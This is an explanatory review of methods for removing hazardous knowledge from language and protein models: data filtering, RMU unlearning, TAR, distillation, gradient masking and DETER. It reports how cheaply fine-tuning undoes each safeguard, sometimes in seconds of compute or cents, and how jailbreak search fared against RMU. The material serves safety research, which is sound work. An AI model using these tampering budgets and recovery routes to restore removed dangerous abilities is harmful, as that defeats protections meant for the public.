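The difference between two losses is hard to interpret, so Rathi and Radford convert it into computation. They first train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot medical loss against the computation used in training. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie close to a straight line, which corresponds to

medical loss ≈ k × C^(−α)

where C is the computation and k and α are constants fitted to the points. They then take a filtered model trained with computation C_f, note its medical loss, and use the line to find the computation C_b with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss. The compute slowdown is

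slowdown = C_f / C_b

For example, suppose an unfiltered model has a medical loss of 3.58 after ten units of computation and 3.2 after a hundred. If a filtered model needs a hundred units to reach 3.58, its slowdown is 100 / 10 = 10.

For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. Under the 20-token rule, computation grows with the square of a model's size, so these slowdowns can be converted into equivalent model sizes. On medical text, the document-filtered model with 1.8 billion weights did about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million, and the token-removal model did about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million.

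The 7,000 figure is much less certain than the 30. The smallest unfiltered model had 61 million weights, so the equivalent of 22 million comes from extrapolating well below the sizes the researchers trained. The test also suits token filtering unusually well. The researchers removed non-medical tokens from the medical papers with the same labelling method they used to build the filter, so the loss covers just the kind of words the filtered models never practised predicting. They acknowledge that loss gives masking an advantage.

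### Exams and open questions

After some training on multiple-choice questions from other fields, the largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, one based on Indian entrance exams and the other on the US licensing exam. Token filtering produced lower scores than document filtering on the US exam and on the medical parts of MMLU. The difference was far smaller than you might expect from the figures of 7,000 and 30, because an exam can't show much difference between two models that are both close to guessing.

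Token filtering slightly lowered scores on MMLU's biology questions but not scores in other sciences or the humanities. A developer would hope for this pattern, since biology is the subject closest to medicine. But the virology and genetics questions counted as medicine, so the biology score excludes the subjects that overlap most with medicine.

Rathi and Radford also trained the models to chat and asked them common health questions, with Claude Sonnet 4 judging the answers. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer, and relevant answers and fluent answers three to four times rarer. Document filtering had a weaker effect. All the models performed about equally well on general requests.

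The wrong answers were sometimes bizarre. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking named bullying, peer pressure and social media. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the token-removal model described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. Nobody is likely to act on answers like these, but others were fluent and false, such as one filtered model's claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A developer would probably rather have the model refuse to answer than make a claim like that.

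### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model that knows nothing about a subject may not be able to learn to refuse questions about it. Earlier work on toxic language found that models trained on less of it were worse at recognising it. To test this concern for medicine, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest chat models to refuse health questions in one sentence and answer general requests normally. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds, repeating the training with three random seeds.

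The token-removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but didn't refuse general requests notably more often. The loss-masking model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model and answered general requests normally. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing general requests almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered models only have to separate words they were trained on from words they weren't. Toxicity is different because most of the words will also have appeared in harmless contexts. To test this, they fitted simple classifiers to the models' activations. The classifiers could tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But in small token-filtered models, the classifiers were much worse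 at telling neurology from infectious disease.

The explanation doesn't account for the document-filtered model, which did worse than the unfiltered model. The form of the refusal may partly explain that result. When the researchers trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused general requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered one. Token removal still did much better.

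A developer can therefore combine token filtering with refusal training, at least when the whole subject is off limits. Teaching the model finer distinctions within the subject would be harder. If the filter had removed everything about nerve agents and pesticides, the model could learn to refuse all questions about both, but it would struggle to refuse someone asking how to synthesize a nerve agent while still helping a farm worker with a pesticide spill.

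### Undoing the filter

To measure tamper resistance, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its medical loss matched that of the unfiltered model. For comparison, they applied RMU, the unlearning method published with WMDP, to an unfiltered model. At the largest size, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many. The RMU model's medical loss started about three times as high as the token-removal model's, but most of that advantage disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning.

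These are ratios between small numbers. *DETER*, which reuses the medical setup, reports that a model with a billion weights recovered from token filtering after 230,000 tokens of fine-tuning, and from document filtering after 100,000. By the rule of thumb for computation, the longer run would take a few seconds on an H100. We can therefore infer very little from a 7,000-fold compute slowdown about how much compute a tamperer would need. The slowdown compares the compute needed to reach a certain loss when pretraining on mixed text, whereas a tamperer can train on medical papers alone.

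O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, by contrast, had not fully recovered after 305 million tokens. Their models were larger and their subject was narrower, but the main reason for the difference is probably how recovery was measured. They tested exam answers, while *DETER* and Rathi and Radford tested how well a model predicts medical papers. A model can quickly improve its predictions by learning the papers' vocabulary and phrasing, long before it has learned many facts.

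### Does filtering work better on larger models?

The slowdown grew with model size for every kind of filtering. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend with other subjects and larger models, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. They removed text on cybersecurity and nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp, but kept text on virology. They measured the compute ratio, which is the fraction of an unfiltered model's training run needed to match the filtered model's loss. As the models grew, the ratio fell on the removed subjects and stayed about level on the rest.

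Roland and colleagues suggest why filtering may affect larger models more. A small model mostly learns grammar and common words, which it can pick up from any text, so losing the cybersecurity papers hardly matters. A larger model has already learned those basics, so more of its further progress on cybersecurity has to come from text on the subject. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models and also found that filtering had a bigger effect on larger models.

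A bigger effect is not necessarily more durable. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their pretraining, whichever safeguard they had. This fits Marosi and Antal's finding that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with progress but becomes easier to close. Roland and colleagues found that larger filtered models recovered less, but they fine-tuned every model on the same half a million tokens per subject, a much smaller share of pretraining for a model trained on 99 billion tokens than for one trained on one billion. They also trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

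### How much do wrong labels matter?

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels 11 per cent of the time. To see what a worse one would do, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random, medical to non-medical and the reverse. If the classifier is right with probability a and each label flips with probability r, the new error rate is

error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

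When a is 0.89, flipping one label in ten raises the error from 11 to about 19 per cent. The first extra errors weakened the filter most, and later ones had less and less effect. But real classifiers don't make mistakes at random. One that misses all the medical text in one language leaves a coherent body of knowledge in the data, which could be worse than missing the same number of scattered words.

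Missing labels cause a similar problem. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data and treated the rest as harmless, the filtered models had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the subjects the filtering was meant to remove. They had learned those subjects about as well as an unfiltered model 85 per cent of the way through training.

Token filtering still worked fairly well without detailed labels. Rathi and Radford labelled whole sentences or documents and gave every token the label of the text it came from. Classifiers trained on these labels were only a little worse at finding medical tokens, and models trained on the filtered text were only a little further from the best trade-off. A larger token classifier could also outperform the much smaller one whose labels it was trained on, but a document classifier trained in the same way did worse than the one that supplied its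 labels.

Starting the filter 40 per cent of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective, as measured by compute slowdown, so a developer can't save money by filtering only the last part of the data. Rathi and Radford take this result as a sign that a developer could filter from the start, release that model to the public, and then train a copy on the removed text for trusted users without starting again.

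### From medicine to dangerous subjects

Rathi and Radford chose medicine because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, even without filtering. Even for medicine they had to use educational web pages, since models trained on ordinary ones did poorly on the exams. Choosing medicine makes filtering easier in some ways. Medical text is plentiful and easy to recognise, and the researchers could get their labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, which a company building the world's most capable model could not do.

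Medicine also has a large vocabulary of its own, which suits a method that works word by word. A passage about planning a cyberattack, however, may use only words that also appear in a guide to running an office network. The token classifier detects words about a subject, but the developer wants to remove whatever text gives the model the ability. Rathi and Radford accept that some influential passages may not look relevant at all.

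They also suggest that the trend with size could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses, or from documents that a search tool puts in its prompt. They did not test their models with medical papers in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use such papers almost as well as an unfiltered one, but those models had been trained on plenty of ordinary biology and medicine. A model with so little medical knowledge that it interprets "a cold" as bad weather might not understand the papers.

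## Training objectives that suppress or isolate knowledge

Developers can train on dangerous text instead of filtering it out. They can use it to make the model worse at the subject, or they can confine what the model learns from it to weights that they later delete. Some of these training constraints run during pretraining. Others only adjust a finished model, and these have proved much easier to undo.

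All of them alter the ordinary training step. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. A step moves every weight slightly the other way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. A developer can change the loss used to compute the gradient, block the step for some weights, or reverse the step's direction.

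### RMU

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published an unlearning method called RMU along with the exam questions that O'Brien and colleagues later used. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) fine-tunes a finished model to disturb its activations on target text. At one chosen layer, it minimises

forget loss = average of ‖new activations − c × u‖² over the tokens of target text

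The direction u is random and stays fixed throughout, c sets how far to push, and the double bars measure distance. A second term keeps the activations on harmless text close to those of the original model:

retain loss = average of ‖new activations − original activations‖² over the tokens of harmless text

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss pushes the activations for every passage about viruses towards the same point. That point is unusually far from zero, and later layers process such large values poorly. An earlier version of the method steered the activations in a direction meant to make them resemble a novice's. Li and colleagues switched to a random direction after further tests showed that the effect came from the size of the push.

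The number α limits the damage to the model's other abilities. For one model with 7 billion weights it was 1,200, so training penalized moving the activations on harmless text 1,200 times as heavily as missing the chosen point by the same distance. RMU takes very little compute because it changes only three layers and needs a few hundred batches of text.

These are the scores of Yi-34B, an open-weight model with 34 billion weights, before and after RMU:

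| Exam | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 75.3% | 30.7% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 49.7% | 29.0% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| MMLU college biology | 88.9% | 84.0% |
| MMLU virology | 57.2% | 22.3% |
| MMLU computer security | 84.0% | 46.0% |

The overall MMLU score fell by only two points, but the model lost nearly everything it knew about virology. In another test, on a smaller model, unlearning law cut the score on jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, from 71 to 37 per cent. One likely cause is that the harmless text came from Wikipedia, so the retain loss did little to protect the subjects closest to the target. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless papers on neighbouring subjects, but RMU worked better without them, because text so close to the target could teach the model the subject again. They left chemistry out of their unlearning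 experiments because they weren't sure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. For example, the model might no longer be able to help the farm worker who asks about pesticides.

RMU resisted jailbreak prompts well. A program that searches for jailbreaks got the original Yi-34B to answer two dangerous questions in under 50 steps each. It got only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps, or seven hours on one processor. But when Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity text, the knowledge came back. They designed RMU for served models, where the provider can apply it after any fine-tuning by customers and just before the model goes live. They acknowledged that it does not protect published weights.

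Later tests confirmed the weakness and found it in other unlearning methods. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tested methods for unlearning hazardous biology knowledge against a range of attacks. Every method failed against at least some of them, and fine-tuning attacks were especially effective.

### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make resistance to fine-tuning part of the training objective. Their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), starts from a model that already has a safeguard. At each of 750 training steps, the program simulates adversarial fine-tuning, checks what is left of the safeguard, and adjusts the original weights so that more of it would survive:

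loss = λ₁ × average of L_resist(weights after a simulated attack) + λ₂ × L_retain(weights before it)

L_retain penalises poor predictions on harmless text and changes in the model's activations on that text. For L_resist, Tamirisa and colleagues trained for high entropy, meaning that the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible next tokens. This kept its predictions on target text uninformative throughout the simulated attack. Maximising the attacker's loss worked less well, because the model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered.

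They then ran 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long, on versions of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model. The results for biology were:

| Safeguard | Other subjects | Target before tampering | Target after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR kept most of its effect where RMU lost nearly all of it, but TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects. The drop was 12.6 points when TAR targeted biology and averaged 10.6 points across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. By comparison, the strong filter in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

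TAR was less effective at protecting refusals, which depend more on a model's propensities than on its knowledge. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time against the TAR model and 72.5 per cent against a model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered a score for conversational quality from 8.1 to 6.3.

The objective covers only the attacks that the developer simulates, and in the original tests TAR was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated attacks. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes a later, critical re-examination of TAR by Qi and colleagues, which *DETER* also cites as evidence that relatively little fine-tuning often undoes unlearning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tests TAR and SEAM, a newer defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire, and concludes that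 such defences are vulnerable to simple attacks.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Perhaps unlearning fails because current methods do it badly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested that idea by giving a model the best behaviour that unlearning could possibly achieve. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the target. They also trained an ideal model, of the same design, on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the ideal model's predictions in both languages, by minimising

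KL divergence = Σ p(token) × log [p(token) / q(token)]

where p is the probability that the ideal model gives to each possible next token and q is the copy's. The divergence is zero when the two agree, and in the experiment it fell close to zero.

The bilingual model now behaved almost exactly like the ideal model, which had never learned Korean. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean text, the bilingual model learned the language much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same predictions, learned about as slowly as the ideal one. The bilingual model must therefore have learned faster because of something its weights still held but its outputs no longer showed. Tests on arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the target, gave the same result.

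Training one model to copy another's predictions is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller models that cost less to run. Lee and colleagues suggest unlearning the target knowledge first and then distilling the model. The new model learns the behavior that the unlearned model still shows, but not the knowledge that unlearning only hid. Distillation made all three unlearning methods they tested, including RMU, more resistant to fine-tuning. In some cases, the new model relearned the target knowledge almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

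The result of distillation depends on how good the unlearned model is. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the model with 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80 per cent for the best method, and the model distilled from it was also less resistant. *DUET* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which copying all the behaviour of a model that had been unlearned too aggressively damaged the new model's general knowledge and didn't properly remove the target.

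#### Paying for part of the resistance

Distilling into a fresh model means training it from the beginning. To save computation, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model instead of discarding it, and then repair it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

When α is 0, the weights don't change, and when α and β are both 1, random values replace all of them. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, a weight of 0.50 with a noise value of 0.20 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. More damage makes the repair take longer, but it also makes the repaired model more resistant to fine-tuning. For Korean, the tradeoff between repair time and resistance was roughly linear.

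At the strongest setting, the repaired model was as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and repairing it took 60 to 80 per cent of the computation that retraining would. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining text, because distillation can use unlabelled text. But training the original model also took computation, so a developer who could label the data well from the start would do better to filter it. The method makes more sense for a developer who already has an unfiltered model or was going to distil the model anyway.

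The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of the method, with α at 0.25, to Google's Gemma 2 2B. It slowed relearning of the WMDP subjects in every configuration, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 per cent on average, and some other methods achieved a similar balance between the two. The researchers attribute this to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining used. A company with the full dataset could test that explanation, but it would cost much more.

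### Confining a subject to a few weights

Knowledge may be hard to remove once it has spread through a model, so a developer could stop it from spreading. In gradient routing, the label on each piece of training text determines which weights that text may change. The developer sets aside some weights for the subject to be removed and deletes them after training.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and hidden units, which process it further. In their main experiment, the researchers reserved one attention head in 32 and 64 hidden units in 4,096 for biology. They treated the training text in three ways:

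| Label | Weights used to make the prediction | Weights changed by the step |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Harmless | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| None | All | All |

For biology text, the training program calculates the whole gradient, then sets it to zero for every weight outside the reserved part. Harmless text trains the rest of the model to work without that part, so that deleting it later does little damage. Most of the text is unlabeled, and the model trains on it normally.

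#### When the labels are wrong

Masking could improve on filtering in how it handles documents that the labels miss. If a filter misses a document about biology, the model learns from it and the developer cannot separate what it learned from everything else. With masking, a missed document might still mostly change the weights reserved for biology, because those weights have specialised in the subject. Researchers call this absorption.

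Shilov and colleagues first tested it on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. A small share was enough to ruin filtering, much as the first few unsafe pictures did most of the harm to image generators. Masking lost its effect more slowly. To quantify the difference, the researchers worked out how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to reach the same Spanish loss, and divided by the amount that the labels had missed:

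leakage = 965,000 tokens / 144,000,000 tokens ≈ 0.007

A fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled in this test. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, though even the largest was tiny.

The gradients partly supported the idea of absorption. Unlabelled Spanish changed the reserved weights much more than unlabelled English did. But both languages produced updates of similar size in the other weights, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of those updates matters as well as their size.

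The main experiment used a model with 254 million weights, 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, and the site's own automatic topic labels. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, 3.7 per cent of the text. A strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. For any given loss on general subjects, masking produced a higher biology loss than either filter. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the masked model's loss was between those of the two filtered models. It had learned from articles that the strict filter removed, but had picked up less biology from them than the weakly filtered model.

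Part of this advantage depends on how one compares the models. At the end of training, both filtered models were better at general subjects than the masked one, because all their training computation went to the remaining text. Comparing at equal loss therefore matches the finished masked model with a filtered model partway through training. Masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5 or 6 per cent, which would be expensive on a very large training run.

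#### Recovery after fine-tuning

Masking resisted tampering about as well as strict filtering. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on all the data. This took 13 million tokens of biology for the model treated with RMU, 85 million for the weakly filtered model, and 92 million each for the masked and strictly filtered models. Masking offers roughly the durability of a good filter when the labels aren't good enough to build one.

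The researchers expect that a user could still supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, as with filtering.

### Several models from one training run

The developer deletes the reserved weights in a separate step at the end, so it can keep a copy of the model from before the deletion. One training run then produces both a full model and a restricted one. The developer could serve the full model to vetted laboratories and the restricted one to everyone else, or publish only the restricted weights.

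Roland and colleagues extended this to several subjects at once. Their models have a large core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. The output of each such layer is

output = core(input) + m₁ × module₁(input) + … + m₄ × module₄(input)

where each m is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. A virology laboratory could have the first module on and the other three off. Four switches give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and a developer who wanted the same choice from filtering would have to train 16 models. Even for the five combinations that the researchers compared with filtering, one run took a fifth of the computation.

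Text on one of the four subjects always updates that subject's module, and half the time it also updates the core. The researchers let it update the core because complete separation would make the model worse at the subject when the module is on. They also switch on a module at random in a fifth of the ordinary batches, which trains the core to work equally well with or without it.

In models with 800 million weights, switching off a module had about the same effect as filtering out the subject, both before and after fine-tuning on half a million tokens. The same fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of an unlearning method. When only half of the training data had labels, the compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 with modules switched off and 0.85 with filtering. Switching off modules therefore removed clearly more knowledge than filtering did, but the model still knew a lot about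 those subjects.

#### Would adding the subject later do as well?

A simpler plan is to train one model on harmless text and then train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, for each subject. Rathi and Radford suggested something similar for trusted users. Shilov and colleagues doubt that later training works as well as including the text in pretraining. In Roland and colleagues' tests, adapters did as well as the modules when used one at a time, but interfered with each other when several were on together. The modules didn't interfere with each other, even though the researchers had never trained with all four on. Nobody has a good explanation for this difference yet. Adapters also did no better than filtering when half of the labels were missing, because the base model had already learned from the unlabelled text.

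Both approaches produced results close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. At 5 billion, the single model with modules was better at virology than the trend predicted, which Roland and colleagues attributed to its training settings. They had not tested the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, which could strengthen or weaken the separation. Modules also cannot help much if the dangerous and useful knowledge are largely the same.

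*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends gradient routing to behaviour learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from a score. The method trains two adapters and uses a monitor to decide which attempts may update the one the developer will keep.

### Suppression during pretraining

A filter simply leaves a subject out, and the model may still learn some of it from what remains. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) use the removed documents to push the other way. Most of the time the model trains normally on the filtered text. After every 50 ordinary steps, it takes one step that raises the loss on removed documents. In simplified form:

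ordinary step: new weights = old weights − η × gradient on kept text

suppression step: new weights = old weights + c × η × gradient on removed text

The number c sets the strength of the suppression. It was 5 for most of the models and 3 for the largest.

The experiment reuses Rathi and Radford's medical setup, with a document filter that removes the most medical web pages (20 per cent of the tokens). Suppression uses only the most medical quarter of what the filter removed. Its effects extend well beyond those pages, making the model worse at predicting research papers and answering medical exams.

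Raising the loss in this way is one of the oldest and crudest forms of unlearning, and it tends to badly damage a finished model's general abilities. During pretraining, the ordinary training steps keep repairing the damage to everything except medicine. Glarou and Jaggi compared this method with six more refined objectives on a small model, including one that trained the model to spread its predictions evenly. It gave the best balance between suppressing the targeted knowledge and preserving other abilities.

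The results depended heavily on whether the ordinary and suppression steps shared the running averages of earlier gradients that training programs use to smooth each step. When they shared these averages, biology loss in the smallest model rose by 25.6, compared with 0.57 when each kept its own. The shared version also looked far more effective at suppressing medical knowledge, but nearly all of that extra effect vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

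#### Comparison at a billion weights

The table gives the results for the largest models, which have 1.03 billion weights. Losses are shown as changes from those of a model trained on unfiltered data. General loss is measured on ordinary web pages, and the biology and medicine columns measure how poorly the model predicts the correct answers to exam questions. The last column gives the amount of medical text needed to bring the loss on medical papers back to the unfiltered model's level.

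| Method | General loss | Biology loss | Medical loss | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

DETER took about 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering, 14 times as much as filtering followed by RMU, and nine times as much as token filtering. It harmed biology performance less than token filtering or RMU did, but more than document filtering alone. RMU had the highest medical loss before fine-tuning but quickly lost almost all of this advantage, so testing only before fine-tuning would have given the wrong ranking of the methods.

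DETER preserved biology knowledge less well in the smaller models. At 113 million weights, it raised biology loss by 1.01, slightly more than RMU did. The favourable result at the largest size comes from one pretraining run per method, with weaker suppression than in the smaller models.

The best time to start suppression also depended on the model's size. In a model with 521 million weights, suppression that started 60 per cent of the way through pretraining took 16.0 times as much fine-tuning to undo as filtering, compared with 13.5 times for suppression from the beginning. But the late start raised biology loss by 1.02 instead of 0.70. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model has to learn to distinguish medicine from other subjects before suppression can damage one without the other, and that larger models learn this sooner.

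Classifier quality matters more for suppression than for filtering. If the classifier wrongly flags a page about nutrition, filtering only removes that page from the training data, whereas suppression may train the model to predict it badly. Limiting suppression to individual medical tokens preserved more of the model's knowledge of biology, but also made the suppression easier to undo.

#### How much is 2.09 million tokens?

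The models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest saw

20 × 1.03 billion = 20.6 billion tokens

and the fine-tuning needed to undo DETER was

2.09 million / 20.6 billion ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent of pretraining.

That takes about 40 seconds on one H100 by the rule of thumb for computation, and costs about four cents at the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume. The text is as long as about 300 average research papers in the WMDP collection. Undoing the document filter costs about a fifth of a cent, so this is a 20-fold improvement, but the barrier is still very low. Glarou and Jaggi themselves call these budgets small.

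The trend with model size is more promising. From the smallest model to the largest, the fine-tuning needed to undo DETER rose about fivefold, from 0.39 to 2.09 million tokens, while pretraining grew ninefold. As a share of pretraining, the fine-tuning needed therefore fell from about 0.017 to 0.010 per cent. For document filtering alone, that share fell much faster, from 0.006 to 0.0005 per cent.

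These figures are far smaller than the 92 million tokens it took to undo masking in a much smaller model, about 2.5 per cent of that model's training data, but the two tests had very different targets. In Shilov and colleagues' test, the unfiltered model had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles, and the tampered models had to match it on more articles of the same kind. In *DETER*, the unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages but the test used research papers, so a tampered model may catch up just by learning the papers' style. Nobody has yet compared masking and suppression on the same test.

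The suppressed models resisted fine-tuning for longer on exam questions, which depend less on style. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their largest models to 0.08 per cent of pretraining, or about 16 million tokens. At that point, the model trained with DETER was still worse at medical questions than the one trained with document filtering, but no longer worse than the one trained with token filtering.

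## Removing viral proteins from biological models

Viral proteins are easier to filter out than medical text, because protein databases record which organism each protein comes from, while medical words appear in all kinds of writing. Some developers of biological AI models have used these records to remove viral proteins from their training data, hoping to make the models less useful for designing dangerous viruses. Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, published a test of this kind of filter in October 2026. It made models worse at viral proteins and hardly affected anything else, but undoing its effect cost at most about $80 in computing, even for the largest models they tested.

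### What a protein language model predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. Models in the widely used ESM family train on strings with some of the letters hidden, assigning a probability to each of the 20 amino acids at every gap. Evolution tends to keep proteins that work, so a model that fills the gaps well has learned something about how proteins fold and what they do. Laboratories use these models to predict a protein's shape, estimate the effect of a mutation or design new drugs.

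Laboratories often want to fine-tune a model on their own data for one task, which is easiest if they have the weights. Biological models are small enough to share, and universities build most of them. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models, found that only about 23 per cent had open weights. However, the models that others build on tend to be open. ESM-2 alone was the starting point for 58 models in the survey. When Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, released its newer ESMC models, its co-founder argued that free tools help researchers everywhere move faster towards cures.

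### Two models released without viruses

Evo 2 is a model of DNA with up to 40 billion weights. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. They kept viruses that infect bacteria. The model predicted the excluded genomes poorly, and its scores for proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins worked in laboratory tests. When the team tried to make it generate such proteins, the results were effectively random. They published the weights, code and data, and warned that later training for a specific task might get round the exclusion.

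According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model with 1.4 billion weights, removed training data related to viruses, as well as some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They compared the model with an unfiltered one trained with the same amount of computation. One test measured how well each model's ranking of mutations by the damage they do correlated with laboratory measurements, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Filtering lowered the average correlation from 0.28 to 0.17 on viral proteins, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 on the rest.

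Neither result shows how long the effect lasts under further training. Other researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 and improved some of the abilities the filter targeted. But as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability came back.

### Five sizes and four filters

Maiwald and colleagues trained models with the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Each model trained on about 315 billion tokens, each a single amino acid. They used four filters. The broadest removed all viral proteins and closely similar proteins from other organisms, which together made up 4.8 per cent of the collection. The second removed only viral proteins, and the third removed only proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans,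 which made up 0.11 per cent. For the 3-billion-weight size, they trained only an unfiltered model and models with the two broadest filters.

They gave the models three tests. One was the training task itself, on proteins that none of the models had trained on. Another was the mutation test, which hides one position in a protein and compares two probabilities:

score = log p(new amino acid | rest of the protein) − log p(original amino acid | rest of the protein)

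If the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 40 per cent and the new one 2 per cent, the score is log(0.02 / 0.40), or about −3, which suggests that the mutation does damage. The laboratory measurements came from 31 experiments on viral proteins and 186 on others. The last test was to predict which amino acids touch when the protein folds, counting only pairs at least 24 places apart along the chain.

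Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the largest model's correlation on viral mutations by 0.124 and its precision at finding contacts in viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points. On non-viral proteins, filtering changed the loss by no more than 0.008 at any model size, and the largest model's contact predictions improved by 0.6 points.

The filter did much less to small models. This is how far the correlation rose between the smallest size and the largest:

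| Proteins | Unfiltered models | Viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Other | +0.232 | +0.231 |

The difference in the first row is almost exactly the gap at 3 billion weights, so the smallest models must have performed about equally with and without the filter. Filtering prevented nearly two thirds of the improvement that a larger model would have gained.

Removing more data had a bigger effect, but with diminishing returns. In models with 650 million weights, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much (by 0.161 instead of 0.102).

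The finding that filtering removes little useful ability depends on what counts as useful. Maiwald and colleagues treat all of viral biology as knowledge to remove, so they count every loss there as a success. Someone designing a vaccine or an antiviral drug would consider that knowledge useful. So might someone studying the viruses that infect bacteria, which the two broadest filters also remove.

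### Most of the effect is in one family

Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5 per cent of the largest model's lost performance on the training task. In the mutation test, the model's correlation fell by 0.342 across six experiments on retroviruses, the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss. The average fall over the other 25 viral experiments works out to about 0.07. The fall was 0.018 in nine experiments on the influenza family.

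A filter can only remove what the model would otherwise have learned, and the unfiltered models were much better at retroviruses than at any other viral family. At 3 billion weights, their loss was 1.05 on retroviruses and 1.64 on the next best family. Those losses correspond to perplexities (e raised to the power of the loss) of 2.9 and 5.2, which means the model had narrowed each gap to roughly that many amino acids out of a possible 20.

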